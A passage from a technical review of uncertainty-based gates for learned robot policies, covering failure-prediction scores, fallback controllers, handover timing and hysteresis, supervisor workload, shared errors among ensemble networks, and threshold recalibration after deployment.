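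A small example shows how strongly this limits the AUROC. Suppose a task has two equally common starting situations, and the policy succeeds 60 percent of the time from one and 40 percent from the other. A perfect score would always rate the second as riskier, but 40 percent of the failures would come from the safer start and 40 percent of the successes from the riskier one. If we paired each failed run with each successful run, the failed run would have the higher score in 36 percent of pairs and the same score in 48 percent. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.60. An AUROC of 0.55 is therefore closer to the best achievable value than it looks, although it is still of little use to a gate.

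### How the results fit together

The AUROC of 0.55 and the balanced accuracy of 72 percent can be roughly compared, because an alarm that is either on or off has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy. Most of the gap comes from two differences between the tests.

The studies differ first in when the program computes the score. Keller and colleagues used only the observation at the start of each run, before the robot had moved. Römer and colleagues computed disagreement at every decision during the run. If the gripper slips halfway through, the first image cannot show it, but later images may show the arm in positions that the demonstrations do not cover. A gate operates during the run, so it can use those later images too. However, some of the successful detections during a run may have come after the failure had already begun.

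The second is how much the situations differ. The favorable studies compare very different situations: the middle of a lane and its edge, a sunny road and a snowstorm, a normal kitchen and one with a moved camera. In Keller's test, the starting situations differ mainly by small shifts in the positions of the objects. The block-pushing task lies between the two, because its conditions stayed the same but the program computed the score throughout each run. Velocity-field disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 64 percent on that task.

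If this explanation is right, larger differences within a task should make failures easier to predict. Keller and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the input at a time. They first checked only whether this affected the scores, without running the policy. In the table, an AUROC of 1 means the score was always higher for the changed observation than for an unchanged one from the same task.

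| Change to the starting observation | Velocity-field disagreement | Action head |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| One typing error in the instruction | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Mild noise on both images | 0.59 | 0.59 |

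Across all the changes tested, stronger responses from the scores tended to go with larger drops in the success rate, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. However, both scores responded more strongly to a typing error than to a target object 10 centimeters from its usual place. Changes to the scene, which the action head detected only moderately well, lowered the success rate by about 40 points. Of the changes it detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 points and others made the policy fail completely.

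The researchers then ran a policy from normal and altered starting situations and compared outcomes within each task. It succeeded in 79 percent of normal runs and 58 percent of altered ones. Success fell to zero with the wrist camera blacked out, to 13 percent with strongly reworded instructions, and to 27 percent when synonyms replaced the names of the objects, while slightly dimmer light and image noise did not lower it. Under these conditions, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement and 0.79 for the action head. The benefit of referral within tasks was 0.40 and 0.46, respectively, although the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of changes and could therefore handle many of them.

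The rise from 0.55 to 0.75 supports the explanation, although the two tests used different policies. The altered situations also make the scores look better, much as the untrained tasks did. A rule based only on which change the researchers had made, and how harmful that change usually is, might predict failure just as well.

In a final experiment, Keller and colleagues altered the input at step 100, while the robot was already moving, and compared the next 50 steps with the same steps of an unaltered run. This experiment is the closest to the conditions in which a gate would operate. Averaged over 12 kinds of change, the AUROC was 0.76 for velocity-field disagreement, 0.79 for the action head and 0.80 for the vision-language head. These values measure how well the scores detect the change. The experiment did not test whether the scores rise early enough to prevent a failure, or how many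 false alarms a threshold would cause over a whole run.

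## Connecting the alarm to a fallback

An alarm prevents a failure only if something else can take control while the robot can still recover. In HG-DAgger's training runs, the fallback was a driver who was already watching the road and holding a steering wheel. For deployment, Kelly and colleagues suggested a "safer, more conservative controller" but did not build one. The builder has to choose the fallback, work out how much time it needs, and decide when the policy may resume control.

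### Choosing a fallback

A person is the most flexible fallback, but how quickly they can help depends on what they were doing before the alarm. A supervisor who is watching with both hands on the controls can react in about a second. Someone called from another task has to stop that task, get to the controls and understand the scene, and a remote operator also needs clear camera images and a working connection. The robot must stay safe in the meantime. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explicitly makes the usual assumption that the robot can pause during the handover, which is realistic for an arm folding cloth but not for a moving car.

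A conservative controller is a second program that drives more slowly and keeps a larger distance from obstacles. It can take over within a fraction of a second, but it has to work in the states where the policy fails. A second network trained on the same demonstrations would probably fail in the same states. A simple program that follows the lane edges and brakes for anything a distance sensor detects is a better choice because it doesn't need training on similar scenes. It still fails if the alarm comes from a broken sensor that both programs use.

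Stopping is the fallback that requires the least understanding of the situation, but it works only if standing still is safe. A car can safely stop on an empty test road but not on a railroad crossing, and a walking robot that freezes in mid-step falls over.

A builder can also combine these fallbacks. If the car stops first and then calls a person, that person doesn't have to hurry.

### A time budget at 5 meters per second

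The distance a car needs, from the moment a problem becomes visible until it stands still, is

distance = v · (t_sense + t_score + t_confirm + t_handover) + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, b the braking deceleration, and the four times are the sensor lag, the computation of the score, the confirmation of the alarm and the handover. Suppose the car travels at 5 meters per second, reads its sensors ten times a second and brakes at 3 meters per second squared. The sensor data arrives 0.2 seconds late, and computing the score takes 0.1 seconds. The gate waits for two more readings before it trusts the alarm, which adds another 0.2 seconds. The car has then traveled 2.5 meters, and braking takes 4.2 more. The handover comes on top of that:

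| Fallback | Assumed handover time | Total distance | What the situation must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | None | 6.7 m | Standing still is safe |
| Conservative controller, gradual handover | 0.8 s | 10.7 m | The controller's sensors and rules still work |
| Supervisor with hands on the wheel | 1 s | 11.7 m | The supervisor sees the danger at once |
| Person called from another task | 5 s | 31.7 m | The policy can drive safely until they are ready |

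In Kelly and colleagues' driving task, the parked cars stood about 30 meters apart, so a person who needs five seconds to take over might do so too late to avoid the next car. When setting the threshold and testing the score, the builder should use the total time the chosen fallback takes as the minimum warning time, which is 2.2 seconds for a safe stop.

The sensor lag and the gradual handover time come from *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025), which tested a system in simulation and on a small race car. There, a program takes over from a human driver instead of the reverse. One model predicts 15 paths the driver might take over the next three seconds, and the alarm goes off if more than half of them leave the track or hit an obstacle. A second model, the copilot, then gradually takes control. On the real car, each prediction took 0.36 seconds. A score that took that long to compute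 would add 1.3 meters to every distance in the table.

The car stayed on the track and clear of obstacles in 93 percent of handovers in simulation and 87 percent on the real track. Most of the failures in simulation came from late alarms. On sudden sharp turns, the predicted risk crossed the threshold too late for the copilot, which plans 1.5 seconds ahead, to recover. Some others failed because the driver was already far off course and the copilot had too little influence at the start of the gradual transfer. On the real car, sensor lag made late alarms worse. These success rates count only the handovers that started, so a danger that never set off the alarm doesn't lower them. Late alarms are a particular concern for a gate based on disagreement between networks, which is a much less direct sign of danger than Fan and Kennedy's check of predicted paths against a map of the track.

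Slowing down early makes every later step easier. At 2.5 meters per second, the safe stop takes 2.3 meters instead of 6.7. Slowing down also eases the conflict between the two conformal thresholds in the invented log, because the builder can use both. The car would slow down when doubt is above 0.6 and stop when it is above 1.42. It would then slow down in 11 of the 20 successful runs but stop in only one. The remaining risk is that in 7 of the 20 dangerous takeovers, doubt was between the two thresholds, so the car would slow down without stopping.

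### Why a bare threshold makes control flicker

Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and six consecutive doubt readings are 0.97, 1.02, 0.99, 1.03, 0.98 and 1.01. Control has passed back and forth five times in half a second, although the situation has hardly changed.

Control can also alternate between the policy and the fallback even when the score has no noise. The fallback steers the car back to a familiar state, uncertainty falls, and the policy regains control. The policy then makes the same mistake, and the cycle repeats until something else changes.

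Rapid switching is dangerous even if both controllers are good. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) notes that a system can become unstable through switching although each of its parts is stable. A deliberately simple example shows how. Let p be a car's position error and h its heading error, in suitable units. At each step, controller A turns the heading error into a position error twice as large, so the new p is 2h and the new h is 0. Controller B does the reverse, so the new h is 2p and the new p is 0. Either controller alone removes any error within two steps. Now suppose the car starts with a heading error of 1, and control alternates at every step, beginning with A:

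| Step | Controller | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 16 |

The error doubles at every step, so at ten steps a second it grows a thousandfold in one second. If each controller instead keeps control for at least two steps, the error disappears.

Control engineers call this minimum stay the dwell time. According to a theorem in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a long enough dwell time always exists when all the systems are linear and stable. Each system has its own measure of error, which shrinks while that system is active. Switching can raise the error by the next system's measure, but after a long enough stay the error has already shrunk by more than the switch can add. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) explains a looser condition that engineers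 also use, the average dwell time, which allows single stays to be shorter than the limit if the average is long enough. This suits a gate, which may have to take control from the policy immediately but can return it slowly.

The theorem doesn't give a dwell time for a neural network policy, which is not linear and may not be stable in the unfamiliar states where the gate closes. When some of the systems are unstable, one known remedy is to spend much more time in the stable ones. For a robot, that means leaving the fallback in control for longer. Engineers have to find the right duration by testing.

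Kelly and colleagues raised the stability problem as an objection to DAgger's random switching, but it applies equally to the automatic gate they proposed. A human fallback can make the problem worse. In their example, pilots notice that an automatic system has reduced their authority over the aircraft and respond more strongly, so the pilots and the system work against each other.

### Steadying the gate

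The most common remedy is hysteresis, which ThriftyDAgger uses: the condition for returning control to the policy is stricter than the condition for taking it away. A gate might close when doubt rises above 1.0 and reopen only when it falls below 0.6. In the example above, it would close at the second reading and stay closed. Hysteresis delays the return of control but not the alarm. If doubt falls by 0.1 per reading, the policy gets control back 0.4 seconds later than with a single threshold.

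LazyDAgger adds hysteresis to SafeDAgger. It still uses SafeDAgger's learned prediction to decide when to request help, but once the supervisor is in control, it can compare the policy's action with the supervisor's directly. It returns control to the policy only when the distance between the two actions is well below the level that triggers a request. An automatic fallback allows the same comparison, but a conservative controller may always drive more slowly than the policy, so the builder may have to compare only the steering.

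Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. They trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and then ran it ten times with each gate, without further training. The policy alone never succeeded. With SafeDAgger's rule it succeeded twice, and control switched between the robot and the supervisor 53 times. With LazyDAgger's rule it succeeded eight times, with 21 switches. SafeDAgger's rule often returned control to the robot before the difficult part was over. However, both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the alarm did not go off when the robot's action was far from the right one, and a better rule for returning control can't fix that.

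A persistence requirement keeps brief spikes in doubt from triggering the alarm. The gate closes only if doubt stays above the threshold for k readings in a row, or for a certain share of recent readings, as in the monitor by Liu and colleagues. With ten readings a second, requiring three in a row delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, or 1 meter at 5 meters per second. For a policy that makes a new plan only once a second, the same rule delays it by two seconds, or 10 meters. The builder should apply the requirement before calibrating the threshold, using the highest level that doubt met or exceeded for k readings in a row in each run. Calibrating on peak doubt instead would set the threshold too high and cause unnecessary misses.

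Smoothed switching changes the commands gradually, which matters for robots that can lose their balance. CubeDAgger combines the actions from the ensemble's members with the person's action at every step, instead of switching between them. The person's action counts for more when it is far from the ensemble's, and each member's action counts for less when its confidence is low. Depending on how the actions are spread, the result is close to their median, their mean or the midpoint between the extremes.

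Kobayashi compared CubeDAgger with EnsembleDAgger on a four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls with a net under its body. EnsembleDAgger gave the policy control early in each run, and the policy moved wrongly. To get control back, the person made exaggerated movements. When control then switched suddenly, they couldn't adjust in time and the robot hit the walls. With CubeDAgger, the person completed three 30-minute training sessions without such incidents, and the trained policies then scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Kobayashi ran only one session with EnsembleDAgger because it was so demanding for the person, so the comparison doesn't show how often these problems occur.

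CubeDAgger adds no fixed delay, but it needs the person's action at every step. When deployed without a supervisor, it combines only the ensemble's proposals, so it offers no independent fallback. A builder could replace the person with a conservative controller, but Kobayashi did not test this.

Mixing actions also brings back the problem of averaging a left and a right turn around an obstacle. Fan and Kennedy compared several ways of handing over control in their driving simulator. Their own method mixes plans instead of actions. It adds random noise to the driver's predicted plan, and the copilot turns the result into a safe plan close to the original. The noise increases over the following seconds until nothing of the driver's plan remains.

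| Handover method | Success | Collisions | Average change in command per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing plans | 93% | 4% | 0.08 |
| Immediate switch | 89% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Mixing actions | 76% | 16% | 0.23 |

Switching immediately was much rougher than mixing actions but also much safer. For a car among obstacles, changing abruptly to a good plan is therefore better than averaging two plans. Averaging makes more sense when the plans differ only slightly, as they often do when a robot is keeping its balance.

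The table summarizes what each remedy adds to the time budget at ten readings a second and 5 meters per second.

| Remedy | Delay before the fallback has full control | Extra distance | Effect on returning control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis, return below 0.6 | None | None | 0.4 s later in the example |
| Minimum stay of 1 s in the fallback | None | None | Up to 1 s later |
| Three readings in a row | 0.2 s | 1 m | None |
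| Gradual handover | 0.8 s | 4 m | Another 0.8 s if the return is also gradual |

A car should therefore prevent rapid switching between the policy and the fallback mainly by returning control to the policy slowly, which doesn't delay its reaction to an alarm. It should require the alarm to persist only briefly before the fallback takes over.

### Testing the gate with a person as the fallback

ThriftyDAgger's ring task, used earlier to compare novelty with learned risk, is also the most direct test of whether a gate improves a finished policy. Hoque and colleagues ran the same test with other gates and recorded how much human help the robot needed with each. The table gives the share of human actions across all 20 assisted runs.

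| Gate | Success alone | Success with help | Requests in 20 runs | Share of actions by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 81 | 18% |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 30 | 11% |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 30 | 10% |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 12 | 6% |
| Novelty and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 27 | 20% |
| HG-DAgger (the person decides) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 23 | 14% |

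The novelty-only row is the closest to HG-DAgger's proposal, since the robot requests help based on ensemble disagreement alone. Success rose from 49 to 90 percent, with 1.5 requests per run. LazyDAgger made the same number of requests, but its success rate rose only from 48 to 55 percent. The timing of requests matters, and ensemble disagreement was a good way to time them on this task.

The samples are too small to rank the policies precisely. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 83 percent. Each policy also trained with its own gate, so differences between rows reflect both the policy and the gate. Comparisons within a row are cleaner because they use the same policy with and without help.

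The conditions also favored the fallback because the person knew the task well and the simulation paused until they pressed a key, so the handover took no simulated time. With that pause, a skilled person could still succeed from the states where the robot requested help, but the results don't show that the requests came early enough for a robot that keeps moving during the handover.

Many of the requests were probably unnecessary. The full method's policy failed 27 percent of the time when it ran alone, which would be five or six failures in 20 runs, but it made 27 requests.

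Hoque and colleagues repeated the test with a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure eight around four pegs, guided by small camera images. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and in all 15 with human help. HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 10 alone and also in all 15 with help. Both needed six interventions in total, but the human took 23 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger. The robot moved at about a centimeter per second, and a separate rule kept it from entering the area around each peg, so a late request for help could do little harm.

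### Asking a question instead of handing over control

Some uncertainty is about what the person wants, and a short answer can resolve it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a gate that chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a takeover:

1. The policy proposes ten different action sequences.
2. A learned model predicts the camera images that each sequence would produce, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words.
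3. The vision-language model estimates how well each outcome fits the instruction. "None of the above" is also an option.
4. A conformal threshold determines which options remain plausible.
5. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks them to take over.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger. The tasks were putting a cup into one of two bins, inserting a block into one of two holes, and placing a nut on a peg in simulation. Half of the instructions were ambiguous, such as a request to put the cup in "a bin". The table shows the average share of each run under human control, counting each question as one step. For the two tasks with detailed results, it also shows success rates after further training on each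 method's takeovers. The original policy succeeded in 35 percent of runs on both tasks.

| Method | Human control: cup | Human control: block | Human control: nut | Later success: cup | Later success: nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy steering | 6% | 5% | 5.8% | 85% | 67.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 10% | 6% | 20% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 16% | 26% | 27% | 45% | 37.5% |

EnsembleDAgger needed the most human control on every task. A likely reason is that the demonstrations contained two correct ways to finish each task, which can raise ensemble disagreement even when nothing is wrong.

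The success rates reflect more than the choice of gate, because only policy steering could ask questions and choose among ten proposals. These abilities had already raised its success on the cup task to 75 percent before any further training. But policy steering also outperformed the other methods when the instructions were clear, with 90 percent success on the cup task compared with 50 percent for HG-DAgger and 40 percent for EnsembleDAgger.

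Policy steering also misses some failures. After the further training, the robot failed in 4 of the 20 cup runs with ambiguous instructions, and in all four it acted when it should have asked. The program checks only two or three times per task, before each main phase. This is reasonable for deciding what to do next, but a robot that can cause damage between checks would also need a continuously computed score.

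### False alarms when one person supervises several robots

A false alarm that makes a car slow down costs a few seconds. One that calls a person also interrupts their other work, and it can delay help for a robot that really needs it. LazyDAgger's measure of a supervisor's workload is

workload = L · C + D

where C is the number of times control changes hands, L the time each change takes, and D the number of actions the person performs. Time is measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because control changes hands twice per takeover. Two takeovers of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If each change takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the person does the same amount of actual correcting.

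Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on people in a study of ThriftyDAgger. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots threading rings. Between requests for help, they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work. Robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots continuously and did not play the game. The table shows averages per session.

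| Gate | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found | Average robot waiting time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 percent more tasks than with HG-DAgger, even though participants were also playing the game. Watching three robots at once was evidently harder than answering requests. SafeDAgger's frequent requests frustrated participants, who felt that the robots kept asking for help in nearly the same situation. But even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 365 of about 626 seconds controlling a robot. At that rate, one person could not supervise many more than three robots.

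How many robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. When 5 percent of runs fail, a gate based on velocity-field disagreement, with a false-alarm rate of 19 percent, raises about 212 alarms per 1,000 runs, most of them false. If each run lasts two minutes, that is 6.4 alarms per robot per hour. A person who needs one minute for each alarm would spend 57 minutes of every hour on nine robots. If the false-alarm rate were 3.3 percent, the same person could handle about 31 robots.

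Robots start queuing for help well before the person supervising them is fully occupied. If alarms come at random and some take much longer to resolve than others, a robot waits about half a minute on average in a group of five and more than a minute in a group of eight. Each robot therefore needs a safe way to wait, and a robot that can't stop safely needs either its own supervisor or an automatic controller that can keep it safe until someone is free.

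## Failures the score misses, and drift after deployment

An uncertainty threshold can't catch failures in which uncertainty stays as low as it is in normal operation, and the right remedy depends on why it stayed low. A gate that passes its tests can also become less reliable later, because the policy, the surroundings and the people who supervise the robot all change.

### Familiar places with no room for error

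Suppose a delivery robot 60 centimeters wide drives along a corridor 2 meters wide and then through a doorway 70 centimeters wide. All the networks steer it 6 centimeters too far to the left. In the corridor this leaves 64 centimeters on its left, but in the doorway it hits the frame. Doubt is low in both places because every demonstration passed through the doorway.

The doorway is the kind of bottleneck that Menda and colleagues acknowledge. In a familiar state, their doubt rule doesn't limit how far the policy's action may differ from the supervisor's. EnsembleDAgger's second rule limits that difference during training, but a robot working alone can't use it because it has no supervisor to compare with.

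Bottlenecks appear in the log as takeovers or failures that cluster in one place while ensemble uncertainty is normal. The builder can mark these places on a map and have the robot slow down there or switch to a conservative controller, regardless of the uncertainty. Where no map exists, a risk predictor trained on the takeovers can trigger the same responses.

### Networks that share a mistake

Disagreement among the networks reveals an error only if they make different errors. If the camera images lagged behind the recorded actions in every demonstration, all the networks learn the same wrong timing. If the demonstrators always picked up the red cup, all the networks may reach for it even when told to pick up the blue one.

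*Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that 43 percent of the failures it analyzed involved a decision error. The robot chose the wrong target in 24 percent of failures and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in 19 percent. The analysis did not measure ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't show how many of these failures would be silent. Some could be, because a robot can reach for the wrong cup with a smooth movement that appears in hundreds of demonstrations.

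The networks can also share mistakes because they start from the same pretrained model. The best measurements of shared mistakes come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one data set, the two models gave the same wrong answer to 42 percent of these questions, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models.

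Using two different base models may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used small classifiers that read a language model's internal state to judge whether claims are true. A second model exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better model's mistakes. Pairs from different model families gave the same wrong verdict in 8.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.4 or 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family, depending on the type of classifier.

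Larger networks may also disagree less for a statistical reason. If each member of an ensemble is the average of 16 independent networks, the variance between members falls to a sixteenth, even where the average is wrong. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) tested this with up to 64 networks per member. Adding networks to each member reduced disagreement and made the ensemble worse at recognizing unfamiliar data. Wide single networks showed a similar pattern, as if each were an average of many smaller ones.

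Other kinds of network raise the same concern. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks with different weights had learned nearly the same function, and that they agreed even when changed conditions increased their errors. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested the idea that members disagree more on data further from the training set, and found that it did not hold for image classifiers trained at the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble's diversity added little to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that one larger network performed as well.

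None of these studies tested robot policies, and disagreement between fine-tuned policies gave some information about failure in the 2026 robot experiments. Still, a result for small driving networks with a few inputs may not hold for a policy with billions of weights.

A shared mistake is easy to recognize after a takeover, because the networks agree with one another and all differ from the supervisor's correction. Adding networks won't help, but a monitor that uses different information might. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether the policy's actions change erratically over time and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. The second check can catch a policy whose actions are consistent but wrong. Sentinel detects failures as they happen but does not predict them, and combining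 the two checks can increase false alarms.

### Changes that never reach the score

A score computed from a policy's embeddings can respond only to differences that the embeddings preserve. Keller and colleagues shifted the reported position of the gripper by 3 centimeters, enough to miss a small object. Their vision-language head did no better than chance at detecting the shift, with an AUROC of 0.50. The head compresses 2,880 numbers from the images and the instruction, and only eight from the robot's own state, into 512, so the eight probably have too little influence on the result. A separate head that used only those eight numbers detected the shift every time.

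Separate heads have the opposite weakness, since they miss unusual combinations of ordinary inputs. When the instruction named objects that were not in the scene, every single-input head stayed at 0.50, while the action head reached 1.00. When Keller and colleagues froze the wrist image for 60 steps during a run, the head for that camera stayed at chance (0.48) because each frozen image was normal on its own. Velocity-field disagreement reached 0.70.

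A builder therefore needs both kinds of head, and should check them by altering each input in turn and seeing whether any score changes. If none does, the gate is missing changes to that input, a problem that ordinary test runs may never reveal.

Some hazards do not show up in the sensor readings. Until the car slides, ice on the road changes none of the measurements that Kelly and colleagues' driving policy received. Doubt depends only on the observation, so two situations with identical observations have identical doubt, however many networks the ensemble contains.

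The typical sign is a takeover that the supervisor had a clear reason for but that nobody can explain from the recorded data. The remedy is to add another sensor, such as a force sensor that stops the arm when it meets unexpected resistance, or a rule that keeps the robot out of places where the hazard occurs.

### Bad luck after a normal start

A gripper can close on a cup exactly as it did in the demonstrations, and the cup can still slip. Keller and colleagues, who traced almost half of the variation in outcomes to chance, also tested how well one result predicts the next. They ran the policy and a stronger policy once from each start, used the results to choose the starts to hand over, and then checked those choices on two further runs. This achieved only 27 percent of the possible benefit, so even seeing the robot fail from a given start is a poor guide to whether it will fail from there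 again.

The builder can recognize these failures by repeating the run several times from the same start and getting mixed results. The starting situation gives no warning, so the monitor has to detect the slip itself, and the fallback has to recover from it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a policy's internal features while the policy runs. On a real stove task, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. In a larger test, with 77 failures, it caught 99 percent, but the alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure began.

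Detecting a failure early does not guarantee recovery. *Body and Soul* identifies recovery as the bottleneck and cites an attempt to predict one policy's failures in which none of four interventions reliably improved success. For this kind of failure, slower contact and a softer gripper may prevent more damage than a better score.

### Unfamiliar but harmless situations

The score can also rise when nothing is wrong. Mild image noise raised the score of Keller and colleagues' wrist-camera head in most comparisons (AUROC 0.82) but did not make the policy less successful. Supervisors who get many such false alarms may start dismissing alarms, including correct ones.

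Römer, Kobras and colleagues try to respond only to novelty that matters. They measure unfamiliarity in the policy's embeddings instead of the raw image, and train the measure on a few of the policy's own successful runs. If the policy has learned to ignore the tablecloth, a new tablecloth should barely change the embeddings. This reduces false alarms, but the same insensitivity can hide a shifted gripper, so a builder who filters out harmless novelty must check again for blind spots.

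Another remedy is to let the policy run in the new condition under supervision. If it keeps succeeding, those runs belong in the calibration set, and adding them will raise the threshold enough for the policy to act in that condition. The higher threshold will also let the policy act in dangerous situations where its uncertainty is equally high.

### Retraining changes the scale of doubt

Once the gate is in use, the most predictable cause of trouble is an update to the policy. Suppose retraining lowers every doubt value by 40 percent, but the situations are just as dangerous. In the invented log, the doubts at the last five dangerous takeovers fall to 0.48, 0.66, 0.54, 0.96 and 0.36. With the old threshold of 1.0, the gate stays open at all five, up from three before the update. It also interrupts only 1 of the 20 successful runs, down from 4. Someone who tracks only the number of alarms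 would conclude that the update had improved the gate.

The scale of the uncertainty score can shift even if the policy's weights don't change. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that look up similar demonstrations while they work and use them as examples. Adding a demonstration to this memory changes what the policy looks up, and so its action and uncertainty. As the memory grew, the appropriate threshold followed different patterns in different groups of tasks, so no single correction factor would have worked.

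A score based on stored demonstrations, such as the one from Keller and colleagues' heads, also drops once someone adds a demonstration of the situation, even if the policy has not yet learned to follow it.

### The gate hides its own mistakes

When an alarm stops a run, as when a human takes over, no one learns whether the policy would have failed. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 runs would fail, and the gate raises 212 alarms and misses 18 failures. After deployment, the builder sees only 212 interrupted runs and 18 failures among the other 788. Based on those counts alone, the policy without the gate could have failed anywhere from 18 times, if every alarm was false, to 230 times, if every alarm was correct.

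Recalibrating the threshold only on successful runs that had no alarm causes more false alarms. Suppose the builder sets the threshold so that 10 percent of successful runs exceed it, puts the gate into use, and then sets a new threshold in the same way from the successful runs that had no alarm. These runs all have peak scores below the old threshold, so the new threshold will be lower even though the policy hasn't changed. It lets through 90 percent of the successful runs that the old one let through, or 81 percent of all successful runs. By the fifth threshold, only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of successful runs will finish without an alarm.

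The solution is to leave a small random share of runs outside the gate's control, wherever a failure would be harmless or a supervisor is ready to step in. If the policy continues after one alarm in ten, the 212 alarms yield about 21 runs with a known outcome. If 3 of these fail, the best estimate is that 14 percent of alarms are correct, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 36 percent. More months of data will narrow the interval. For a car on a public road, the alarm has to be replayed in simulation instead.

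### Supervisors change as the policy improves

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a better self-driving system probably makes its safety driver worse at stepping in. A driver who rarely needs to act watches the road less closely and trusts the car more. The driver's chance of success also depends on which failures the system still produces, and these change with every version.

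For this reason they reject the takeover rate as a measure of safety. Suppose a car gets into 20 dangerous situations per month and the driver catches 95 percent of them, which makes 19 takeovers and 1 miss. A year later the car gets into only 10 per month, but the driver catches 80 percent, which makes 8 takeovers and 2 misses. Takeovers have fallen by more than half, but misses have doubled.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues also warn against trusting a long downward trend in takeovers. Any update can make a system worse, and a forecast based on past takeovers won't reflect this until the next failure. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

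Their argument draws on reasoning and earlier research, and they did not measure drivers' alertness. If it is right, HG-DAgger's reliance on the last quarter of takeovers has a drawback, because by then the supervisor has spent the most time watching the policy do well. If the supervisor has begun to step in later, the threshold will be too high.

Regular drills can show whether a supervisor is becoming slower to respond. The trainer introduces a harmless fault without warning, such as a steering error on an empty test track, and times the response. If response times grow, shorter shifts and changes of task may help.

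### Recalibrating in rounds

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues respond to the shifting scale by choosing a new threshold after every update. Their robot acts when its estimated uncertainty is at or below the threshold and otherwise asks an expert for the next action. The estimate comes from a small network trained to predict how far the policy's action would be from an expert's. Some of the training examples were cases in which the policy had looked up misleading demonstrations.

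The procedure limits how often the robot fails with the expert's help, which is what a user ultimately cares about:

1. The builder chooses the highest acceptable failure rate ε, a permitted error probability δ and a list of K candidate thresholds.
2. The robot performs N fresh calibration runs with each candidate, asking for help whenever its uncertainty exceeds that threshold. It has to repeat the runs for each one, because asking at a different moment changes everything that follows.
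3. For each candidate, the program counts the failures F and calculates the probability of F or fewer failures in N runs if the true failure rate were exactly ε.
4. A candidate passes if this probability is at most δ/K. Dividing by K allows for the fact that one of many candidates might pass by luck.
5. Among the candidates that pass, the program picks the one with the fewest requests for help.

Suppose the builder accepts a 20 percent failure rate, wants 95 percent confidence and tries ten thresholds with 200 runs each. A threshold passes only if at most 25 of its 200 runs fail, an observed rate of 12.5 percent. The robot must complete all 2,000 runs again after each update. To keep the guarantee over several rounds, the builder must also divide δ by the number of rounds, which makes the test stricter.

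In simulation, the system met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and task group. In the twelfth, it reached 78.9 percent against a target of 80. With one of the policies, using the learned estimate to decide when to ask the expert for help gave an average success rate of 72.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent when the system asked equally often at random moments. As the expert's corrections accumulated in the memory, the success rate rose and the system asked for help less often.

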